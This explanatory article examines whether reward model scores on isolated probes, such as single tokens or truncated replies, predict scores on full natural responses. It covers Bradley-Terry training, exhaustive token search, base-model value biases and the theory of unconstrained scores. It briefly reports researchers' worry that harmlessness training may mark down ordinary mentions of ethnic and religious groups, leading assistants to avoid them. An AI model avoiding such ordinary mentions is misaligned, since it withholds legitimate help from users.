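# How Well Reward Model Scores on Isolated or Synthetic Inputs Predict Behaviour on Natural Responses

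## What does a reward model compute, and what would it mean for a probe to predict its behaviour?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that response. Developers of AI assistants use this number to choose among candidate responses or to train the language model that writes them. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

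A reward model returns a score for any text, including text that no assistant would write. Researchers can therefore test it with probes, which are inputs built for that purpose, such as a single word, a random string, or a reply with a deliberate error. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* argues for this practice on the grounds that a reward model needs no clever prompting and produces no long output to interpret, so a researcher can compare almost any inputs and see which scores higher.

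People usually want to know, though, how the reward model behaves on natural responses, meaning complete replies that a person or a language model would plausibly give to a real prompt. A probe's predictive validity is how well its result predicts that behaviour. Because the prediction is about the reward model and not the people whose preferences it estimates, a probe could have perfect predictive validity for a reward model whose scores most people would dispute.

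### From base model to reward model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols. For each token in a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which depends on that token and everything before it. A last layer turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers take a language model (the base model) and replace that last layer with a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the final hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. All the weights below the head therefore start out as those of a text predictor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT assistants, describes reward models made this way. They had 6 billion parameters and began as language models already trained on human-written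 demonstrations.

A chat template joins the prompt and response into one sequence, which the reward model takes as input. The template wraps each message in special tokens that mark where the turn begins and ends and whether it is the user's or the assistant's. Templates differ between model families, so the same exchange becomes a different input for reward models from different families. The template also wraps probes, so when a researcher scores the single word "love" as a response, the model processes the user's question, the markers around it, the marker for the assistant's turn, the word, and usually a closing marker.

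The head normally acts on the hidden state of the last token only, as Lambert explains, and in training that token comes at the end of a complete reply, so training does not determine what the score should be halfway through a sentence. An Interconnects post illustrates this with a public reward model's scores on twelve growing prefixes of one sentence. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The highest score, 2.377, went to a fragment that breaks off at "what do you", while the finished question scored 1.298. One sentence and one model prove little in general, but those jumps are hard to read as judgements of quality. The same post reports that developers commonly penalise truncated replies heavily during reinforcement learning because their rewards vary so much.

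### What the training fixes and what it leaves free

Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Even on ordinary replies, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on only 72.4% of the time, and the choices of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time.

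To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model first developed for matches between players. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_c$ to response $y_r$, for prompt $x$, as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

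$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Subtracting 10 from both scores gives −8 and −9. The difference is unchanged, so the probability and the loss are too, and the loss does not favour either pair of scores during training.

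The two responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses it to define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A poor response to one prompt may therefore score 2 while the best possible response to another scores −8.

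Some developers take steps to fix the level of the scores. The InstructGPT team shifted all scores after training so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which sets one overall constant but not the separate constant for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) takes the median or minimum score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own constant for every prompt. It therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Whether the level means anything depends on how the model was trained, so a researcher who downloads a reward model should not assume that it does.

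Score levels vary widely between published reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score single tokens as complete responses to one question. Across the tokens shared by all ten, the average score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. Two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork averaged −30.4 and −9.3, although they ranked fifth and third on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The spread differed too, with a variance of about 12 in one model and under 0.001 in another. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap between two scores is in principle the log-odds that a human would prefer one response to the other, but developers often modify the loss, so a one-point gap in one public reward model need not match a one-point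 gap in another.

### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The developer samples n responses to a prompt from the policy, the language model whose responses are scored, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged and affects only which reply the user gets. The drift from the policy's usual output is modest. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For n = 16, the bound is about 1.8.

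Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The penalty is there to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. The ideal solution has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* derives:

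$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels, so the free constants don't change the ideal policy. Gaps between scores can change it greatly. If one response scores one point above another, its relative probability is multiplied by 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

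Best-of-n and reinforcement learning therefore have different requirements for a reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. That is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the top response, but not for fast reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even when those responses are all ranked correctly.

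The free constants can do damage in one common practice, where developers sample several responses to each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them. Lambert describes keeping either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the second method keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. This method compares scores across prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine how those scores should compare.

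### The range of inputs

Probes differ in how closely they resemble something an assistant might write. The table lists them from least to most natural, using invented responses to the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?"

| Input | How a researcher gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | Draws characters or tokens by chance | "qv7 lor]] trema" |
| Single token | Takes one item from the vocabulary as the whole response | "light" |
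| Searched-for string | Runs an algorithm that swaps tokens to push the score up or down | "sunlight wonderful !! because yes" |
| Templated sentence | Fills a slot in a fixed frame | "Leaves turn yellow because of cold." |
| Edited reply | Changes one attribute of a real reply | The reply in the last row, with "Great question!" in front |
| Reply with a planted error | Makes one statement in a real reply false | "The yellow pigments break down and reveal the green ones." |
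| Sampled reply | Lets a policy answer the prompt | "The green pigment breaks down and reveals yellow ones that were there all along." |

An edited reply and its original form a counterfactual pair, two responses meant to differ in only one attribute. Exhaustive token search covers the single-token row completely by scoring every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models. Scoring every two-token string would take billions of inputs, so Christian and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm for longer sequences.

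The order in the table is only approximate, because naturalness depends on the prompt. Christian and colleagues gave their ten models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" is a good reply to that question, but most of the vocabulary, which includes fragments of computer code and runs of whitespace, is not.

A fluent, natural response can still be out-of-distribution for the reward model, meaning unlike the prompts and responses it was trained on. The natural responses that matter most in practice are on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy that the reward model is being used to select from or train, and these may not look much like the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the kind of text that the labelers compared. Eisenstein and colleagues found on a summarisation task that reward models with the same training data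 agreed less and less about the policy's summaries as reinforcement learning went on.

### Three things a probe might predict

The most ambitious prediction is that natural responses will get about the same score as a probe that shares their feature. If the probe scores −4, for example, they should score near −4. There is seldom reason to expect this to work, because training does little to fix the absolute level of the scores.

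A ranking is a more reasonable target. A probe could rank responses, predicting that replies containing the higher-scoring token will beat replies containing the lower-scoring one. It could also rank reward models, predicting that the model that penalises a word most heavily in isolation will also penalise it most heavily in real replies. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau therefore ignores score levels. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. It is noisy when there are few items. Two unrelated rankings of ten reward models will produce a tau beyond ±0.25 about a third of the time.

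The remaining target is the effect on the score of an attribute, such as flattery, length or the mention of a particular group. The effect has a direction, which is whether the attribute raises or lowers the score, and a size, which is the average change across otherwise similar replies. The size is most informative when compared with the usual score differences between a policy's replies to the same prompt. If the candidates in a best-of-n selection typically differ by two points, an attribute that changes the score by 0.2 points will rarely decide which one is selected.

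A probe can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, a researcher might suspect that a reward model favours praise for the user. The token "Great" scores −4 as a whole response to the question about leaves, and the token "Leaves" scores −7, a gap of three points. The researcher then scores a full reply, which gets 2.1, and the same reply with "Great question!" in front, which gets 2.4. The probe predicted the direction correctly, but it overestimated the size of the effect by a factor of ten, and its scores were more than six points too low. It also gets the ranking wrong if the policy offers a fuller reply that has no praise and scores 3.5, because a three-point bonus would put the flattering reply first, but the actual bonus of 0.3 leaves it second.

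This kind of split also occurs on natural responses. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out human comparisons of ordinary replies varied by less than a percentage point. Yet when two models with base models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 sampled responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

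## What have single-token scores shown?

Exhaustive token search ranks every token in the vocabulary by its score as the whole response to one prompt. Each token needs its own run of the model, but because every token is tested, the researcher knows which one-token response scores highest and which scores lowest. Christian and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, taking the idea from a programmer who had argued for checking mathematical functions on all four billion possible inputs instead of on a sample.

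Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 language models and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Newer reward models have since appeared, and in March 2026 *One Bias After Another* named a later Skywork model as the leader of the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2. The 2025 findings therefore describe one generation of fairly small open models.

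### The highest and lowest tokens

One of the ten is GRM-Gemma2-2B, by the developer Ray2333. Six of its seven highest-scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" were spellings of "love", because the vocabulary has separate tokens for versions with different capitals or leading spaces. The top score was 4.56. The seventh answer was "felicity", followed closely by "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that every stranger's life is as full as one's own. The lowest scores, around −9.5, went to slurs, words for murder and rape, and Hitler's name, but also to "pathologist" and "ransomware".

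The same developer's GRM-Llama3.2-3B had three spellings of "freedom" at the top of its list, and much of the bottom was fragments of computer code. A Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 had "disputed" third and "opinion" fourth. The twenty lowest tokens included both "Democrats" and "Republicans" for ArmoRM, another Llama-based model, and "airlines", "semesters" and "droughts" for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model.

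The overall ranking is sensible, with pleasant abstractions at the top and atrocities and gibberish at the bottom. The details are much less orderly and vary between models that all did well on the same leaderboard. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers cannot treat such models as interchangeable. That conclusion holds for the inputs they tested, but two reward models could disagree about "airlines" and still agree about nearly every reply a policy would write.

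All ten score distributions are skewed. Most tokens cluster at the low end, with a thinner tail of higher scores, so the models separate high-scoring tokens more finely than low-scoring ones. The vocabulary probably explains some of this, since most tokens don't answer the question and there may be little difference between one non-answer and another.

### Sentiment, framing and word frequency

To avoid junk tokens, Christian and colleagues turned to words that human experts had already rated for emotional tone. One of their two word lists, AFINN-111, rates words from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). More positive words got higher scores, as one would hope for a question about the greatest thing ever. In eight of the ten models, the score also changed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones.

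When the researchers changed "greatest thing ever" in the question to "best thing ever", the scores barely changed. With "worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and on average the steeper slope moved to the negative side, although only five of the ten models showed this individually. The researchers compare the result to a framing effect in human choice. People choosing between an eventful holiday with large drawbacks and a bland one tend to pick the eventful one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. A simpler explanation would also fit the result. A reward model may give widely spread scores to words that could answer the question and similar scores to words that could not, whatever their tone.

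Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well on both. A researcher measuring how much a reward model values a concept would therefore get different answers from the two questions, even after reversing one ranking.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The relation was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspected this might be because positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis while holding sentiment constant. The relation was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They describe the effect as surviving the adjustment. It did for "worst" but mostly disappeared for "best", so these results don't support a general rule that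 reward models overvalue frequent words. They suggest that the base model's knowledge of which tokens are common carries over into the reward model, and they call for more research on this.

### Names of identity groups

Among the lowest-scoring tokens are many words for ethnic, religious and sexual groups. Some are slurs, which any developer would want to score badly, but others are ordinary names. When Christian and colleagues added each token's scores on the "best" and "worst" questions, the lowest sums for GRM-Gemma2-2B included "Asians", "Africans", "Hispanics" and "Jews". Other models' lists mixed such names with code fragments and unrelated words like "glanced" and "deposits". Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of training for harmlessness. Reward models may have learned to mark down any mention of these groups as a precaution, which could lead assistants to avoid mentioning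 them, they warn.

The scores are consistent with that account but are weak evidence for it. A reply that names an ethnic group as the worst thing ever is hateful, so a low score there is correct. The same name is a strange answer to the question about the best thing ever. A reward model could score the bare name low on both questions without penalizing a respectful reply about the group's history. To find out, a researcher would have to score replies that mention groups as people ordinarily do.

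### Comparison with human rankings

Christian and colleagues also used EloEverything as an outside standard for the rankings. This website shows visitors pairs of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia, asks "Which do you rank higher?" and turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The dataset held about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items by 12,515 users. The researchers gave the ten reward models the same items as responses to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The items averaged 2.1 words, so this test went slightly beyond single tokens.

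The average Kendall's tau between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. The average between pairs of reward models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, a typical reward model ordered about 64% of item pairs the same way humans did, and two reward models agreed on about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

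The site's users ranked some items far higher than the models did. They put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Electronics" was 78th for the users and 3,966th for the models, and "Black people" was about 203rd for the users and 6,591st for the models. This last result slightly strengthens the worry about identity groups, because the human raters did not rank the phrase low when they compared it with other items. However, preferring one item to another on a website is a different task from declaring a group of people the greatest thing ever.

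The human ranking is also a rough standard. The users chose to take part and had no incentive to answer truthfully. They saw pictures, which the reward models did not. Coverage was uneven, with "Evolution" appearing in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six. Ratings based on six comparisons are mostly noise, which lowers the tau that even a perfect reward model could reach. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that the users were probably unrepresentative but treat the data as a useful independent baseline.

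Even with a better human sample, the comparison would not test whether single-token scores predict how reward models score full replies. It measures whether reward models agree with people about isolated concepts, and a model could agree with people about every concept on the site and still rank full replies badly.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the base model?

"Love" topped one ranking and "freedom" topped another, which suggested that reward models retain something of their base models. Christian and colleagues (2025) tested this with regressions that predicted the tau between two reward models' token rankings from four factors: whether the models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on RewardBench. Each factor predicted similarity on its own, but when all four were included, closeness on RewardBench accounted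 for nearly all of the predictive power. The best-fitting regression kept only closeness on RewardBench (coefficient 0.69) and a shared base model (0.05), and explained 80% of the variance.

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives the base model a larger role. It cites the same earlier analysis and attributes over a quarter of the variance in how the models ranked tokens to the base model (R² = .27). This figure is for the base model alone, without adjusting for benchmark rank.

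Both statements can be true because the two predictors, base model and benchmark performance, overlap in this sample. The three highest-ranked models all started from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The next three started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the three after that also came from the Llama 3 family, so models ranked close together usually shared a family. A regression on ten such models cannot be used to tell with much confidence whether they rank tokens alike because they share a base model or because they perform alike on the benchmark. Separating the two explanations requires varying the base model while holding the training fixed, as the 2026 paper later does.

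### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues looked for a systematic pattern behind "love" and "freedom". Psychologists often sort human concerns along two dimensions, agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships with others ("family", "friends", "love"). The researchers used a published dictionary of agency and communion words to build a list of 263 entries. They had the same ten reward models score every entry as a response to 54 prompts, then compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words.

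On the 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the 27 negative prompts, which asked for the worst thing, so the Llama-based models don't simply score agency words higher whatever the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves, they would overlap by more than 80%, so the average difference between the families is modest.

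The 54 prompts are also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers made 27 versions of one positive question by combining three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for one word, and did the same for the negative question. The result is robust to wording, but these prompts don't test whether it carries over to a different subject, such as advice about a job offer.

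A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. If these differences reflected what the reward models treat as good, they should have reversed too. They may instead reflect something about the words themselves, such as how familiar they are to each base model.

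In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues returned to the 2025 token scores and included verbs and adjectives, which are ungrammatical answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They found the same trends as for nouns and infer that grammar has little effect on reward model scores here. If so, these scores may mostly reflect how well a word's associations fit the question, and much less how good a reply it makes.

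### The same pattern in the language models

If the pattern comes from the base models, it should be visible in them before any reward training. Language models have no reward scores, so Christian and colleagues ranked words by next-token probability instead. They compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on 82 nouns in both vocabularies. On positive prompts, agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma, and negative prompts again reversed the order. This held for both the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained to act as assistants.

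The researchers then turned the difference between two language models into a reward score of its own. The idea comes from the formula for the ideal policy in reinforcement learning. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. Any two language models can be treated as if training the first had produced the second. The logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's then gives the reward that would have led to this change. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, a high value means that such training would have encouraged the token.

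In practice the raw log-ratio is dominated by junk. Suppose Gemma gives some code fragment a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. Neither model would ever produce it, but the ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9. Suppose also that Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40% of the time. Any user would notice that difference, yet its log-ratio is only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With $p$ for the first model's probability and $q$ for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

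$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The code fragment now scores about 0.000000003 and "Freedom" scores 0.35.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer positive prompts with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tested whether eight candidate measures could recover those words from the probabilities alone. With the chat template from training, four measures, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, put all ten words in their top ten. Without the matching template, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version that weights by only the second model's probability. The researchers preferred the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

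On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the most characteristic of Llama 3.2 3B relative to Gemma 2 2B, out of 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

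"Friend" was sixth on the Llama side of the lists, although it sounds more like communion than agency. Near it were "Un", "Cur" and "Har", which look like the beginnings of longer words. A token's probability in a language model measures how likely a reply is to begin with it, while its single-token score in a reward model rates it as a complete reply. The two measurements agree on "love" and "freedom", which are complete answers, but there is less reason to expect them to agree on word fragments.

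### Training reward models from different base models

In a final, controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from a Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved the Skywork-trained models every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each saved copy.

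The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, until about a third of the way through training, and then stopped narrowing. During that time, each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". Across the finished models, the amount of data affected the gap, but its source made little difference. It took an estimated 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

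This is much better evidence than the regression, because the data and training method are the same for both base models. It shows that the base model can affect single-token scores after an ordinary amount of preference training. The general size of the effect is less certain, because the experiment covers only two small base models and one pair of value dimensions. Each point in the data comparison is also a single trained model, so it is hard to know how much the gap would change with another random seed.

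The researchers also trained reward models from a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, and these favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did. The gap between these models and the Llama-based ones had not closed at 106,000 pairs, and on the Skywork data it seemed to widen during training. The threshold of 100,000 pairs is therefore specific to the comparison of Llama with Gemma.

Ray2333's reward models were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but a large gap remained between the Gemma-based and Llama-based versions, which further complicates the threshold. These models keep the base model's text-predicting layer, and their training includes a term that preserves the ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this may also preserve the base model's leanings, but they did not test this separately. The pair of models that first drew attention to "love" and "freedom"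 comes from this series, so the most quoted example may show the base-model effect at its strongest.

### From token scores to behaviour

In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues call the "ecological validity" of their findings uncertain, meaning they do not know how far the results carry over to the conditions in which reward models are used. They note that studying a reward model alone leaves out the policy it trains and the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. They also say that one-word answers strongly limit how the results can be interpreted.

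Christian and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper, writing that the bias produces "meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior". As evidence, they count the communion and agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in each reward model. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. They argue that a policy trained on a reward model will reflect that model's top-scoring tokens most.

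That step needs support, because the ideal policy depends on the starting probabilities as well as the reward. GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "felicity" at 4.469 and "love" at 4.344. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that difference would multiply the probability of "felicity" relative to "love" by about 3.5. If the starting policy was 1,000 times more likely to produce "love", the trained one would still be almost 300 times more likely to. The problem is worse for some of the reward models that the researchers trained themselves. At the end of training on the Skywork data, the top token for the Llama-based one was "groot". For the Qwen-based one it was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of the word "merchantability" from software licences, which an assistant is unlikely to start giving as an answer.

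The inference is safer for words that a policy already uses. "Love" and "Freedom" are both natural responses when a user asks for the greatest thing in one word, so the probe and the real reply are the same text. If a reward model scores "Freedom" higher, best-of-n selection with that model would return "Freedom" whenever both words were sampled and no other sample scored higher. But few real prompts ask for a single word, and in a 300-word reply the choice between an agency word and a communion word is only one of many influences on the score, alongside accuracy, length and tone.

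The 2026 paper does not directly test whether single-token scores predict behaviour on natural responses, either in its main experiments or in its appendices. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the reward models or score complete replies to ordinary prompts. They changed the behaviour of only one language model, the authority-minded Gemma, which they trained on example answers without a reward model. For longer text, they rely on the 2025 paper's search for high-scoring strings of several tokens, which they describe as preliminary evidence.

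## Why can scores on unfamiliar inputs mislead?

Preference training directly adjusts only the scores of the replies in its dataset. The scores of other inputs, such as single words, random strings or new replies, are side effects of that training and of what the base model had already learned. These scores can be sensible, as the broadly orderly token rankings of Christian and colleagues suggest, but the training does not guarantee this.

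### Scores that never enter the loss

The problem is clearest for unfinished replies. Some developers use a reward model to steer a language model while it writes. At each step, the language model proposes a few next tokens, the reward model scores the unfinished reply with each of them added, and a formula combines these scores with the tokens' probabilities. In some versions, the reward model was trained only on complete replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a reward model can assign any value to an unfinished reply.

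The proof is short. Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris is the capital" as the preferred reply and "Lyon is the capital" as the rejected one. If the reward model scores them 3 and 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13. The score of the fragment "Paris is" appears nowhere in that calculation, so the loss is 0.13 whether the fragment scores 50 or −50. Rashid and colleagues express this through the contributions $d_j$ of individual tokens, which add up to the score of the text so far:

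$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} d_j .$$

Training uses the complete reply's total score, and many sets of token contributions add up to the same total. If "Paris is the capital" has four tokens and scores 3, the tokens could contribute 1, 1, 1 and 0, or 50, −50, 50 and −47.

Rashid and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to the correct value. It could rank complete replies perfectly, yet it would be useless for steering a language model as it writes. At every step before the last, all candidate tokens would get the same score, so the language model's output would barely change.

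The researchers also ran a small check with people, using 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones. Each group had only about ten pairs, and fewer after the researchers dropped ties, so one or two different choices would change these figures a lot.

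Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reward models ranked 84% to 93.5% of held-out pairs correctly using scores at the last token, but only 48% to 60% using scores from halfway through the replies. Guessing would give 50%, and only the two largest models reached 60%.

The first half of a reply contains enough information for better than near-chance accuracy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports an average test accuracy of 88% for reward models that use either whole replies or only the first half, and 70.5% for models that use only the first tenth. Nikulkov also got up to 88.9% at the halfway point, with almost no change in final accuracy, by adding two loss terms that pull each intermediate score towards later scores. The near-chance results therefore come from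 what standard training leaves out, as the theorem suggests.

### From unfinished replies to one-word replies

"Paris" can be the beginning of a longer reply or a complete, correct answer. Most reward models receive these as different inputs, because the chat template puts a closing marker after a complete reply. Nikulkov's halfway scores come from positions in the middle of a reply, which have no marker. A single-token probe usually includes the marker, so the head computes its score at the same kind of position as in training. The theorem is about the unfinished "Paris", and its reasoning applies to the complete answer only to the extent that the training data lack replies like it.

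Very short replies seem to be rare. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models, gives average response lengths for two widely used Anthropic preference datasets, 88 tokens for helpfulness and 46 for harmlessness. Replies in Meta's own data for the next generation were longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 284 tokens overall, with 130 for reasoning and tool use and 463 for coding. *WorldPM* (2025), which builds preference pairs from the StackExchange forums, notes that very short replies are relatively uncommon there too.

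Averages can hide a minority of one-word replies, and none of these figures is a count of them. But a few such replies would not be enough to determine how the reward model ranks single tokens. An exhaustive token search compares one-word replies with each other, so the training data would directly constrain its results only if it included pairs in which both replies are a single word. If labelers compare a one-word reply with a full paragraph and prefer the paragraph, the reward model may learn that one-word replies are poor. That would lower all the single-token scores without determining their order.

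A single-token score is also hard to read as a forecast for replies that begin with that token. The value of an opening depends on what the language model would write next, and a single-token probe contains no information about that. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two openings. The first leads half the time to the best possible reply, which scores 6, and half the time to a reply that scores −6, so it averages 0. The second always leads to a reply that scores 4, so it is better on average even though the best reply begins with the first.

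### How a network fills the gaps

The theorem describes the scores that the loss permits, which aren't necessarily the scores a trained reward model gives. The loss also permits any score for a natural response outside the training data, because that score never enters the loss. Yet Nikulkov's models ranked most held-out replies correctly. They could do so because a neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so a change that raises one score also changes others.

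Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how a score moves. They assume that training changes only the linear head and leaves the layers below it alone. One small training step on a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ then changes the score of any other response $\bar{y}$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle ,$$

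where each $h$ is the final hidden state for a prompt and response, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the reward model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A response gains if its hidden state is more like that of the preferred reply, and loses if it is more like that of the rejected one.

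Suppose hidden states have only two entries, with (3, 1) for the preferred reply and (1, 1) for the rejected one. The difference is (2, 0). Training on this pair changes a one-word response's score in proportion to the dot product of its hidden state with (2, 0). That product is 4 for a word with hidden state (2, 0), whose score rises, and −2 for a word with hidden state (−1, 0), whose score falls, although neither word was in the training data. If the base model represents "kindness" somewhat like a kind reply, training on kind replies will raise the score of the bare word. This would produce orderly token rankings without any one-word training examples. The ranking would also depend on how the base model arranges its hidden states, which fits the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models.

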